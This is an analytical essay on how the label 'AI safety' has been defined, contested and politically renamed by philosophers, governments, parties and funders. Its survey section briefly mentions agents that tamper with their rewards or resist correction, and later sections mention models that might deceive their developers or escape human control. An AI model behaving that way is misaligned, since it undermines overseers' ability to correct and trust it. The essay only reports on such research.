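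In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Brian Chen (2023), policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, advised people concerned with present harms to "resist the broad political banner" of AI safety. He relies on political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American civil rights. President Truman's administration presented protecting Black Americans from white mobs as a "right to safety", defined as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made state violence seem legitimate so long as officials followed procedure. Reformers turned from ending violence to modernising the police, and the prison system grew.

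Chen fears that "safe AI" will likewise leave activists with nothing to demand except audits and reports. In the hospital, an auditor might check whether the model misses sick patients without asking whether managers bought it to employ fewer nurses. The historical analogy is suggestive but doesn't prove that the word caused the outcome, since American prisons grew for many reasons. Chen also doesn't consider a drawback of refusing the word. If a ministry gives money and committee seats to "AI safety", people who decline the label leave both to others.

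### A definition that covers every harm

In 2025, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini proposed that a project is AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, a definition they call the Safety Conception. They ask which definition would be best to have, not how people use the term. They judge each definition by whether it explains what the field's central projects have in common and whether it would help to reduce harm.

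Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal conflicts with two tendencies in the field, defining AI safety by catastrophes from future systems and treating it as a branch of safety engineering. Counting only work that uses engineering methods would exclude much of the philosophy of alignment, proposals to license powerful models, and theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power. They add that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to an AI that pursues its own goals.

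They argue against the first tendency by pointing out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from, so assigning the two problems to different fields would be arbitrary. They also imagine two papers that report similar experiments, with only one presented as a way to reduce risks from future systems. A field devoted to catastrophic risks would accept that paper and reject the other, although readers would learn the same thing from both, so the label would depend on how the researchers presented their work and not on what they did.

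The definition excludes some research. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over others often have little to do with preventing harm, and the same is true of explaining a decision to someone simply because they deserve an explanation. Justice for people whom AI has already harmed is also a different aim. This lends some support to Chen, because the excluded topics include much of what he wanted critics to keep asking about.

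Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms should publish in the same places, that companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should consider projects that never mention catastrophe.

### What 383 papers were about

While these philosophers argued for a broad definition, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh looked for evidence that the published research was already broad. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work on 1 November 2023. They wanted papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with terms for building, running or retiring a system. They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following citations from 11 influential ones. They then excluded papers that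 were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use.

They sorted the remaining 383 papers by the risk addressed. From most papers to fewest, the risks were:

1. *Noise and outliers*, such as wrong labels or corrupted images in the data.
2. *Lack of monitoring*, including systems whose decisions nobody can explain.
3. *System misspecification*, where designers misunderstand what the system is for.
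4. *Lack of control enforcement*, including agents whose goals differ from people's preferences.
5. *Unsafe exploration*, where an agent does damage while learning.
6. *Adversarial attacks*, such as inputs designed to fool a model.
7. *Non-stationary distributions*, where conditions change over time.
8. *Undesirable behaviour*, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction.

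The few papers directly about existential risk were in the last group. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that about two-thirds of all the papers proposed or tested practical remedies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making technology safe and shouldn't be equated with preventing extinction.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's search partly produced this result. Including "robust" brought in many papers on noisy data by people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers, although the rule about motives removed some of these. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge leaving out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, where people worried about superintelligence usually publish. They therefore have good evidence that plenty of peer-reviewed research makes AI safer without mentioning extinction, but not of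 what most people who call themselves AI safety researchers work on.

### Whether so broad a term can guide decisions

Suppose a university has money for one post in AI safety. One applicant tests whether models deceive their users, another studies errors in hospital software and a third works on privacy. All three qualify under the Safety Conception, so the university can't use it to choose among them or to find someone competent to judge all three. Albergotti objected that no agency or profession has the capacity to deal with every effect of AI.

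People who hold the narrow view also deny that they share the aim. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post on the EA Forum, says the goal is not to "prevent all harms from AI" but to use AI to reach a very good long-term future without killing everyone on the way.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that the definition only decides which projects are eligible. They think funders should then rank the eligible projects by how much harm each would prevent, and governments should consult whoever knows most about the harm in question. Work on catastrophe would no longer get priority automatically but would keep it if deserved, though they suspect that it wouldn't be.

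This answer deals with which projects are eligible but makes ranking them sound easier than it is. To compare a project on deception with one on hospital errors, a funder needs some estimate of how likely AI is to escape human control, and the two sides disagree about that. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent and someone who thinks it negligible could both adopt the Safety Conception and fund different projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also compare a broad field in which every project is judged on its merits with narrow fields that exclude good projects. But funders in a broad field could also favour some projects regardless of merit, and a foundation could support several narrow fields according to their merits.

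Kasirzadeh defends a broad definition on political grounds, arguing that it would let lawmakers regulate failures they can observe without deciding whether superintelligence is possible, and let engineers, ethicists and security specialists work together. A little evidence suggests that a broad description attracts support. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. It found that 68 percent of respondents wanted the field to have higher priority, compared with 47 percent in a similar survey in 2016. The survey report warns that differences between the two surveys' definitions may explain the increase, and the respondents might not have supported work on extinction.

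Kasirzadeh answers the objection that today's remedies won't work on superintelligence by arguing that safety engineering has always advanced gradually. Aircraft inspectors, for example, developed strict rules over decades by learning from failures. But people who fear extinction think the first serious AI failure might leave nobody to learn from it, a possibility that the history of aviation can't rule out.

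Aviation, nuclear power and medicine show that people can share general principles of safety while training separate specialists, so a broad term need not prevent expertise. The specialties would still need names. A commenter on *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This* recalls that some people worried about extinction tried for a while to call their cause "AINotKillEveryoneism". If "AI safety" covered every harm, a university could advertise a post in one named specialty, but it would still have to decide which specialty to pay for.

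## How governments and parties changed the word "safety"

"AI safety" became an official term in November 2023, when Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. By June 2025 both governments had removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The institutes kept studying most of the same subjects after the renaming, and the main ones dropped were bias and fairness. In 2026 Americans were using "safety" as a label for one side in an election campaign.

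### The summits and the network of institutes

Later hosts gave the summits other names. South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where safety was one of three themes, alongside innovation and inclusivity. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave much of the agenda to jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and presented "impact" as a move from declarations to practical results. France and India also wanted investment in their own AI industries, and calling the meetings safety summits would have done little to promote those industries.

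At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". His delegation included nobody from the US AI Safety Institute, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a March 2025 WIRED report. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI development. Britain said the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*.

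The institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and in December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then neither the British nor the American institute had "safety" in its name, which probably made the old title awkward. Other governments kept using the word. Australia set up an AI Safety Institute, and in May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute agreed to share research findings with it.

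### Britain's new name and the reasons for it

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributed the new name to the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also gave the institute a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's scientists and a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. On the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services, and he presented the whole package as a way to encourage economic growth.

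Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start". But the government announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". These statements are compatible only if the institute had never done much work on bias.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", and that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Parallel Parliament (2025) records the same warning in a written statement to Parliament that day.

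That warning was missing from the February press release, which was about criminals and hostile states. Kyle may have adjusted his description to suit his audience, as Tyndall did with science, since a security conference is an obvious place to talk about enemies. Or he may have had more room in a letter.

The press made the change sound bigger than it was. Fortune (2025) reported that Britain had explicitly given up work on disinformation, which neither the press release nor the letter mentions. Computing reported that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime.

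### Safety and security as technical terms

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security by whether anyone intends the harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operation.

They illustrate the difference with a message, m, that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice attaches a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short number calculated from the message. Bob receives m′, calculates CRC(m′) and compares it with S. If noise has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ.

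A precaution that works well against accidents can be useless against an opponent. A checksum doesn't stop Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, because she can write her own message, calculate the correct checksum and send both. Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which depends on a secret key, k, that only she and Bob have. Eve knows how the code is calculated but can't calculate it without the key.

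An AI system can likewise be safe without being secure, or the reverse. A self-driving car may handle ordinary traffic well and still let a hacker take control. A medical system may protect its records from every intruder but give some patients worse advice because of biased data. Each problem can also lead to the other, since a hacker who takes over a car can crash it, and an attacker can exploit a known bias to spread disinformation.

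By these definitions, a model that is biased or pursues goals its designers never intended is a safety problem. A security institute that followed Lin and colleagues strictly would leave both problems to others. Kyle dropped bias but kept the danger from the models themselves, so his division between safety and security differed from the engineers'.

Kyle's examples don't fit their definition of security either. Someone who makes abuse images with a program that works as designed has not attacked the program. By security, Kyle meant national security and policing, which are mainly about protecting the country and its citizens, not AI systems. Much of this agenda also counted as "safety" in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which, as Lin and colleagues point out, included malicious use, so a minister could have kept the old name and still set up the criminal misuse team.

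### What the British institute did afterwards

The government had published the institute's first priorities in November 2023, under the headings dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, system safety and security, and loss of control. Comparing that list with the institute's later work shows roughly what changed.

| Subject | November 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons and cyberattacks | Priority | Priority |
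| Loss of human control over AI | Priority | Kept, with new money for alignment research |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included under societal impacts | Continued as "human influence" |
| Biased outputs | Included under societal impacts | Left to other government programmes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | No dedicated team | New criminal misuse team |

In July 2025, five months after "safety" was removed from its name, the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, initially of about £15 million. The partners included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million. The institute also tested companies' models for signs of misalignment in 2025 and 2026. By Lin and colleagues' definitions, both the fund and the tests are safety work, although the institute now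 has "security" in its name.

The AI Security Institute's other work from 2026 shows the same mixture. It published a report in May on whether advanced AI will become harder to oversee, and a study of how quickly models are getting better at hacking without human help. In June it released a benchmark, in five languages and in both text and speech, on how AI systems respond when users probe their identity. The benchmark is about AI's effects on ordinary people and has little to do with crime or defence.

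The renaming coincided with growth in alignment research and an end to the focus on bias. Kyle's claim that the work would not change was roughly right about research on losing control of AI but wrong about research on discrimination. The funding doesn't show that the new name caused the growth, because the institute had listed loss of control among its priorities from the beginning, and models were becoming more capable, which was reason enough to spend more on it.

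AI Now, where Heidy Khlaaf works, saw the change as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence, and warned that these systems' vulnerabilities themselves threaten national security. The partnership with the Ministry of Defence's scientists supports the first claim. But in its brief statement, AI Now does not distinguish between testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon and advising the army to buy the model.

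By November 2026 the AI Security Institute had moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The institute described its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", a description that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

### Instructions to American researchers

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI but kept the institute. He also ordered that American AI systems be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

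WIRED obtained the consequences for researchers in March. The institute worked with a consortium of outside organisations, more than 280 at its height, which signed a standard research agreement. According to the reprint in EMEA Tribune, NIST had sent the partners a new version with these changes:

- It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills that members should bring.
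- It asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".
- It no longer mentioned tools for labelling synthetic content or tracing where content came from.
- It asked one working group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

"Ideological bias" partly replaced "fairness". Researchers had mostly used "fairness" when they studied unequal treatment of groups, whereas Trump's complaint was about the political slant of AI systems. In *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, Smith (2025) connects the new wording to Trump's January order and objects to treating research on bias as ideology. Political slant is also a proper subject for research, and WIRED cited studies that found it could work against either side. One, from 2021, found that Twitter's recommendation algorithm was more likely to show users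 right-leaning views.

An unnamed researcher at one partner organisation said the meaning of the removals was obvious, and predicted AI that would be "unfair, discriminatory, unsafe, and deployed irresponsibly". Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a non-profit laboratory that was also a partner, was less surprised. She thought the changes came more or less directly from the White House and that the institute had to rewrite its plan "to continue to exist". Cost-cutters working for Elon Musk had recently targeted NIST, and dozens of its employees had lost their jobs. WIRED could not establish who ordered the changes, or whether they would affect most of the researchers' work.

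### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He explained the change in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promising that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The old institute had relied on voluntary agreements with AI companies and had no power to regulate them, so it is unclear which limits he meant.

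*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The group had campaigned to keep the institute and had good reason to emphasise continuity. In an opinion piece, by contrast, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

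The centre's published duties support both of them. Under President Biden, the institute was supposed to find out whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and Lutnick kept all of this work. He told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and to keep making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models.

The biggest change concerns deception. The old institute's tasks included finding out whether advanced models might become deceptive and dangerous. Lutnick's list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only for the AI systems of America's adversaries, which may have back doors built in. An American model that deceives its own developers doesn't obviously fall under this heading, though the centre could still study it as part of its general work on national security risks. A list of duties also doesn't show how staff spend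 their time.

Lutnick also gave the centre two jobs unrelated to preventing accidents: defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and helping ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Foreign regulators who receive its advice on testing models now have to consider whether that advice also serves American industry.

### What happened to the consortium

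The consortium kept "AI Safety Institute" in its name for almost another year. On 29 May 2026 NIST (2026) renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, citing a 2020 law, Trump's January 2025 order and his July 2025 AI Action Plan. Its purpose was now to build a measurement science that would "promote the development and use of AI". FedScoop called this part of a "trend away from safety".

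In its *AI Consortium FAQs* of July 2026, NIST attributes the new name to "augmented goals" and expects much of the earlier work to continue. It planned six groups. One was to restart earlier work on chemical and biological security, and another was to develop ways of assessing AI's risks and impacts. A third, the Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations group, was to study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning so that intelligence analysts could rely on language models. Its partner was an agency that funds research for American intelligence services. NIST was thus willing to study misinformation that might affect intelligence agencies, a year after it had dropped the labelling of synthetic content for the general public.

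NIST expected the groups' work to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that much of it had stopped. An interruption could have harmed the research more than any change of title.

The FAQs also restrict what members can say about the consortium. A member may describe its role in public only by using NIST's text, which refers to "innovative and secure development and use of AI". NIST forbids any further statement about the consortium and asks members to submit opinion pieces for clearance. A university therefore can't describe its consortium work as AI safety research without breaking its agreement, though NIST may only want to stop companies from using its name as an endorsement.

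The consortium had already lost some of its interest in social harms. Its Society and Technology group became the Safety & Security group, even though a participant had argued that bias and discrimination affect every part of evaluating AI. Tech Policy Press published this account as part of a complaint that public projects had gone from "ethical" to "trustworthy", "responsible", "safe" and finally "secure" over about ten years. The complaint comes from someone who opposed the change and lost, but in this case the word "safety" did replace social concerns, before other officials removed it too.

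### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", citing the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when the president said he couldn't stand the word "artificial". An online poll and a speech to the United Nations followed before he signed the order.

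The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever American law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The new term therefore includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for human purposes, such as a program that forecasts electricity demand. Because the change of name applies equally to the oldest systems, new technology can't explain it.

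Agencies complied unevenly. A day after the order, NIST's general page on AI was titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but it still linked to the agency's "AI Risk Management Framework". The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Trump called people who did so "the enemy".

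By late October, the skills NIST wanted from consortium members included "Super Intelligence Governance" and "Super Intelligence security vulnerabilities". NIST had dropped safety, trustworthiness, responsibility, fairness and red-teaming from the consortium's original list, but kept explainability and psychometrics.

The new name causes a problem for people who worry about superintelligence in the older sense. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, but under the executive branch's vocabulary, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would cover nearly all the software that agencies call AI. Representative Ted Lieu of California has said that Congress will use the term only for models at or near superintelligence in the older sense, so American law and agencies may soon define the term differently.

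### "Woke AI" and censorship

American conservatives came to distrust "AI safety" largely because the phrase also covered work on bias and content moderation. They had complained for years that the people who moderated online content censored them, and by February 2024 companies had put some of the people who checked models for bias into the same departments. That month Musk posted a meme that labelled Google's and OpenAI's models "racist" and "woke". In November 2025 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) described one of the president's July orders as an order "to prevent woke AI in the Federal government".

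The administration kept some of the older vocabulary. In his June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump took credit for "accelerating responsible AI adoption". NIST had removed the phrase "responsible AI" from its partners' agreement, but the administration apparently accepted it when it described using more AI.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (21 September 2026) is the fullest version of the censorship argument. The foundation, which campaigns against restrictions on online speech, argues that people who once policed social media are now trying to oversee AI. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's posts without banning him, such as delaying each one for seven days or making readers answer comprehension questions first. In 2023 OpenAI appointed him to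 a committee that advised on grants for projects to involve the public in setting rules for AI. Those rules could include how a chatbot should discuss public figures and disputed opinions.

The foundation raises a real issue, because hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about politics, and whoever decides which answers are "safe" has some power over what they read. But most of its evidence is about people's associations. It objects that the head of METR, which evaluates AI models, has argued for open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets over half its money from the federal government. Neither fact is relevant to whether METR measures a model's abilities correctly. The foundation also treats judging speech and testing abilities as the same work, but a test of whether a model can break into a computer network involves no judgement about anyone's speech.

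### The backlash of September 2026

The foundation's report appeared during a much larger dispute. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an employee of Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts warning that the company's technology might destroy humanity. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the posts drew 173 million views within about two weeks. Legislators called for regulation, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Musk, supported developing ways to "pace" the most advanced AI. Critics then began calling people who had given such warnings "doomers", "woke" or followers of effective altruism. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account saying that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

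Matthew Petti made a policy case against the safety movement in the libertarian magazine Reason on 22 September, arguing that it was making AI less safe. He said that strict controls would leave the technology to an unaccountable monopoly, and that banning uncontrolled research would stop the public from understanding AI or building defences against its misuse. He noted that some of the loudest warnings came from inside the companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at 10 percent. Petti also objected to the forecast *AI 2027*, in which even the happy ending has the American government forcing every AI laboratory under the president's control.

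Petti wrote for a magazine that opposes most regulation, but borrowed the concept of TESCREAL from Gebru and Torres, who wanted more regulation and had used the concept against the same movement. Concentration of power is a serious objection to licensing a few companies, and supporters of AI safety often worry about it too. It is a weaker objection to independent audits or a duty to report accidents, which leave smaller developers free to compete.

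Johnston tried to find out who was spreading the criticism. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 Twitter posts, identified dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. All nine existed before Coxon's resignation but became much more common after it. He found that much of the activity came from an overlapping group connected with the White House, the AI industry and its political organisations. These included the campaign group Leading the Future and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which helps pay for such campaigns.

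Other accounts did not fit this explanation. Johnston names two prolific critics with no known ties to the industry, Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and mentions a few people on the left who dismissed the warnings as industry hype.

His evidence shows that people with a financial or political interest helped spread the criticism, but not that they coordinated it. A dramatic resignation would have produced a surge of posts even if every critic had acted alone, and keyword searches for hostile phrases can't measure what share of all criticism came from insiders. His nine categories also include the claim that existing liability law can substitute for new regulation, which is an ordinary legal argument rather than an attack.

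Johnston was also taking part in the quarrel, since he founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies. He accepts that wealthy donors support many of the groups warning about AI and that they deserve scepticism too. Both sides were inviting readers to discount an opinion because of who funded it, as critics had done in 2023 when they said that talk of extinction served AI companies.

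### "Pro-safety" and "pro-innovation" in the midterms

Six weeks later American voters chose a new Congress. The news site Transformer tracked spending by AI-focused political action committees (PACs), which raise money to support or oppose candidates, and labelled each one "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety". Transformer's main funder also pays for a good deal of AI safety research. Gage, who runs the progressive non-profit Higher Ground Institute, drew on the tracker's figures in *The AI factions* (2026) but argued that its two labels hide the real divisions.

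AI-focused PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, of which $44.4 million was "pro-safety" and $27.9 million "pro-innovation". The "pro-safety" money came from two groups with different aims.

| Network | Label | Main sources of money | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Pro-innovation | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | One federal law to override state laws on AI | Lost all three competitive general-election races it picked |
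| Public First | Pro-safety | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for the most advanced AI, backed by both parties | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Pro-safety | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they targeted lost |

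Greg Brockman is president of OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, so the contest between the labels was partly a contest between the two companies' leaders. Their staff did not divide strictly by company, because employees of both gave to Dream NYC, an ally of Public First.

Public First's supporters believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The people behind Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, whom Gage calls populists, think the main problem is who controls the technology, and they want the Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. Public First wants both parties to take up the issue, and supported Republicans as well. The labels didn't indicate a candidate's party in one Florida district, where Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future helped the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

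Gage counts defeats for all 11 of the populists' targets, but only ten people lost, because both groups opposed the Republican senator Jon Husted. She warns against crediting the groups' money, since most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The same swing could explain why Public First did well with Democrats and badly with Republicans. These results are poor evidence that voters were choosing "safety" over "innovation".

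Many voters had concerns that neither word describes. They voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, where the usual complaints are about electricity, water and land. AI ethics researchers had been writing about the environmental impact of large models since before ChatGPT, but they had no PAC of their own.

Guardrails Alliance says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic". Public First's non-profit arm had taken $40 million from Anthropic.

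## What grant programmes paid for under each name

Research funders have to decide what belongs to a subject, and they usually do so in writing. A call for proposals describes which work is eligible, and the list of awards shows what the reviewers chose. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's terms, the call gives a label's manifest concept, and the awards come closer to its operative concept. The table compares six programmes that opened between 2015 and 2025.

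| Programme | Sum | Funders | Years | Work it invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants | About $7 million | Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy | From 2015 | Making AI "robust and beneficial" |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $27 million | Omidyar Network, Reid Hoffman, Knight Foundation and others | From 2017 | Applying the humanities and social sciences to AI |
| Fairness in AI | Up to $20 million | US National Science Foundation, Amazon | Calls in 2019, 2020 and 2021 | Computational research on fairness |
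| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | Awards in 2023 and 2024 | Systems whose safety researchers can support with rigorous evidence |
| Responsible AI UK | £31 million | UK Research and Innovation | From 2023 | Responsible and trustworthy AI, across disciplines |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Ten American foundations | Five years from 2025 | AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security |

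Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) announced the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund as a way to bring disciplines other than computer science into the development of AI. Omidyar and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gave $10 million each, according to GeekWire. In MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, the Knight Foundation's president said the work "must not only involve technologists". The first grants went to nine organisations and concentrated on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles.

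Autonomous vehicles also appear in the National Science Foundation's safety programme, and criminal justice appears in both its safety and fairness programmes. The names therefore don't correspond to separate technologies. A funder could have supported work on self-driving cars as ethics in 2017 and as safety in 2023, though different people would probably have done the work.

Responsible AI UK, led by the University of Southampton, is broader still. Its largest projects study AI in policing, the limits of language models in medicine and law, and ways for people without technical training to audit AI. The foundations behind Humanity AI avoided all four usual labels. One of these foundations, Omidyar, has now supported research on AI's social effects under both "ethics" and "humanity".

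### One competition, several labels

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) invited researchers to make AI "robust and beneficial", the phrase from the Puerto Rico letter. The call, which Hibbard (2015) forwarded to a mailing list in *Request for proposals*, offered $6 million for projects in fields including computer science, law, public policy, ethics and economics. When the institute chose 37 teams, however, it announced them under the headline *$11M AI safety research program launched*, and it now lists the awards under the title *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

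The donors used different labels. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000 to Musk's donation. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* records this grant under "Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction". GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, which explains the grant, calls the competition an important step for "the nascent field of AI safety research".

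Applicants saw the mildest of these labels, while the most direct one appeared in the donors' records. Tyndall similarly described science differently to different audiences. But the institute used "AI safety" in a public headline, so it can't have been trying hard to hide the term. The institute also began calling the Puerto Rico meeting an "AI safety conference" in 2015, and the wording of the grants may simply have followed that change.

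The programme funded work on the most ambitious questions under its mild label. One grant went to AI Impacts, a project that studies when AI will be able to do almost anything a person can, and how people could make that transition go well. The project would have had trouble qualifying under FAccT's later rule against "purely hypothetical" problems.

Open Philanthropy later called its programme "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence", as its update on the 2015 grants shows. This was narrower than "AI safety" in the broad sense, because "advanced" excludes most of the systems that AI ethics researchers study. The programme later became "Navigating Transformative AI", which drops the reference to risk. In November 2025 the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving, explaining that it now worked with many donors besides Good Ventures and that a coefficient multiplies whatever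 it is next to. Neither reason concerned AI, and the new name did not change the boundary between safety and ethics.

### How Congress drew a line through science

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded AI research under the names "fairness" and "safety". Before the agency existed, Congress had argued over what it should count as science. In his 1999 book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn studied two occasions when legislators had to decide whether social science belonged.

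The first was the creation of the National Science Foundation (NSF), between 1945 and 1950. Some senators wanted it to pay for social research. Their opponents thought such research was too close to politics, and many natural scientists feared including it would weaken support for the new agency. The 1950 law listed the mathematical, physical, medical, biological and engineering sciences, and "other sciences", so the NSF could fund social science but did not have to.

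Senator Fred Harris reopened the matter in the 1960s by proposing a separate foundation for the social sciences. Congress instead amended the law governing the NSF in 1968 to name them explicitly. Gieryn explains the two decisions mainly by what politicians and scientists needed from the boundary at the time. But social research had also become more quantitative and more useful to the government between the two decisions, so the boundary did not move for political reasons alone.

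The period between the two laws is the more useful precedent. The NSF began to fund some social research in the 1950s, and it favoured projects that looked like natural science. The label officially excluded nobody, but it still made some kinds of sociology easier to fund than others.

### Two calls from the same agency

ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness* reports that the NSF and Amazon would each commit up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI. The NSF's safety programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), had a similar budget of $20 million over two years, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The two programmes make a good comparison because the NSF ran both under the same basic rules for judging merit.

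In its 2021 fairness call, NSF listed transparency, accountability, inclusivity, harmful bias and participatory design among the topics. It expected the research to lead to "broadened acceptance of AI systems". It acknowledged that different statistical measures of fairness can give conflicting answers, and that choosing between them "goes beyond the technology domain". Yet the lead investigator had to have expertise in computer science, and every project had to show "computational innovation".

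This is a milder form of the 1950 compromise. The agency's social science directorate co-sponsored the programme, and NSF pointed out in 2022 that some winning teams included social scientists. But a sociologist could not lead a project without that expertise, however good the research question. The 2017 ethics fund had started from nearly the opposite assumption.

The safety call asked for something else. An applicant had to explain in plain English what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, name the conditions under which the claim held, and test it by simulation or on a prototype. Anyone asking for more than $800,000 had to experiment on a real system. The NSF also ruled out three kinds of work that a reader might expect to find under "safety":

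- research that makes a system safer only because it makes it more accurate
- work that applies existing machine learning without dealing with its safety
- defences against deliberate attackers

The last exclusion follows the engineers' distinction between safety and security, two years before the British government blurred it.
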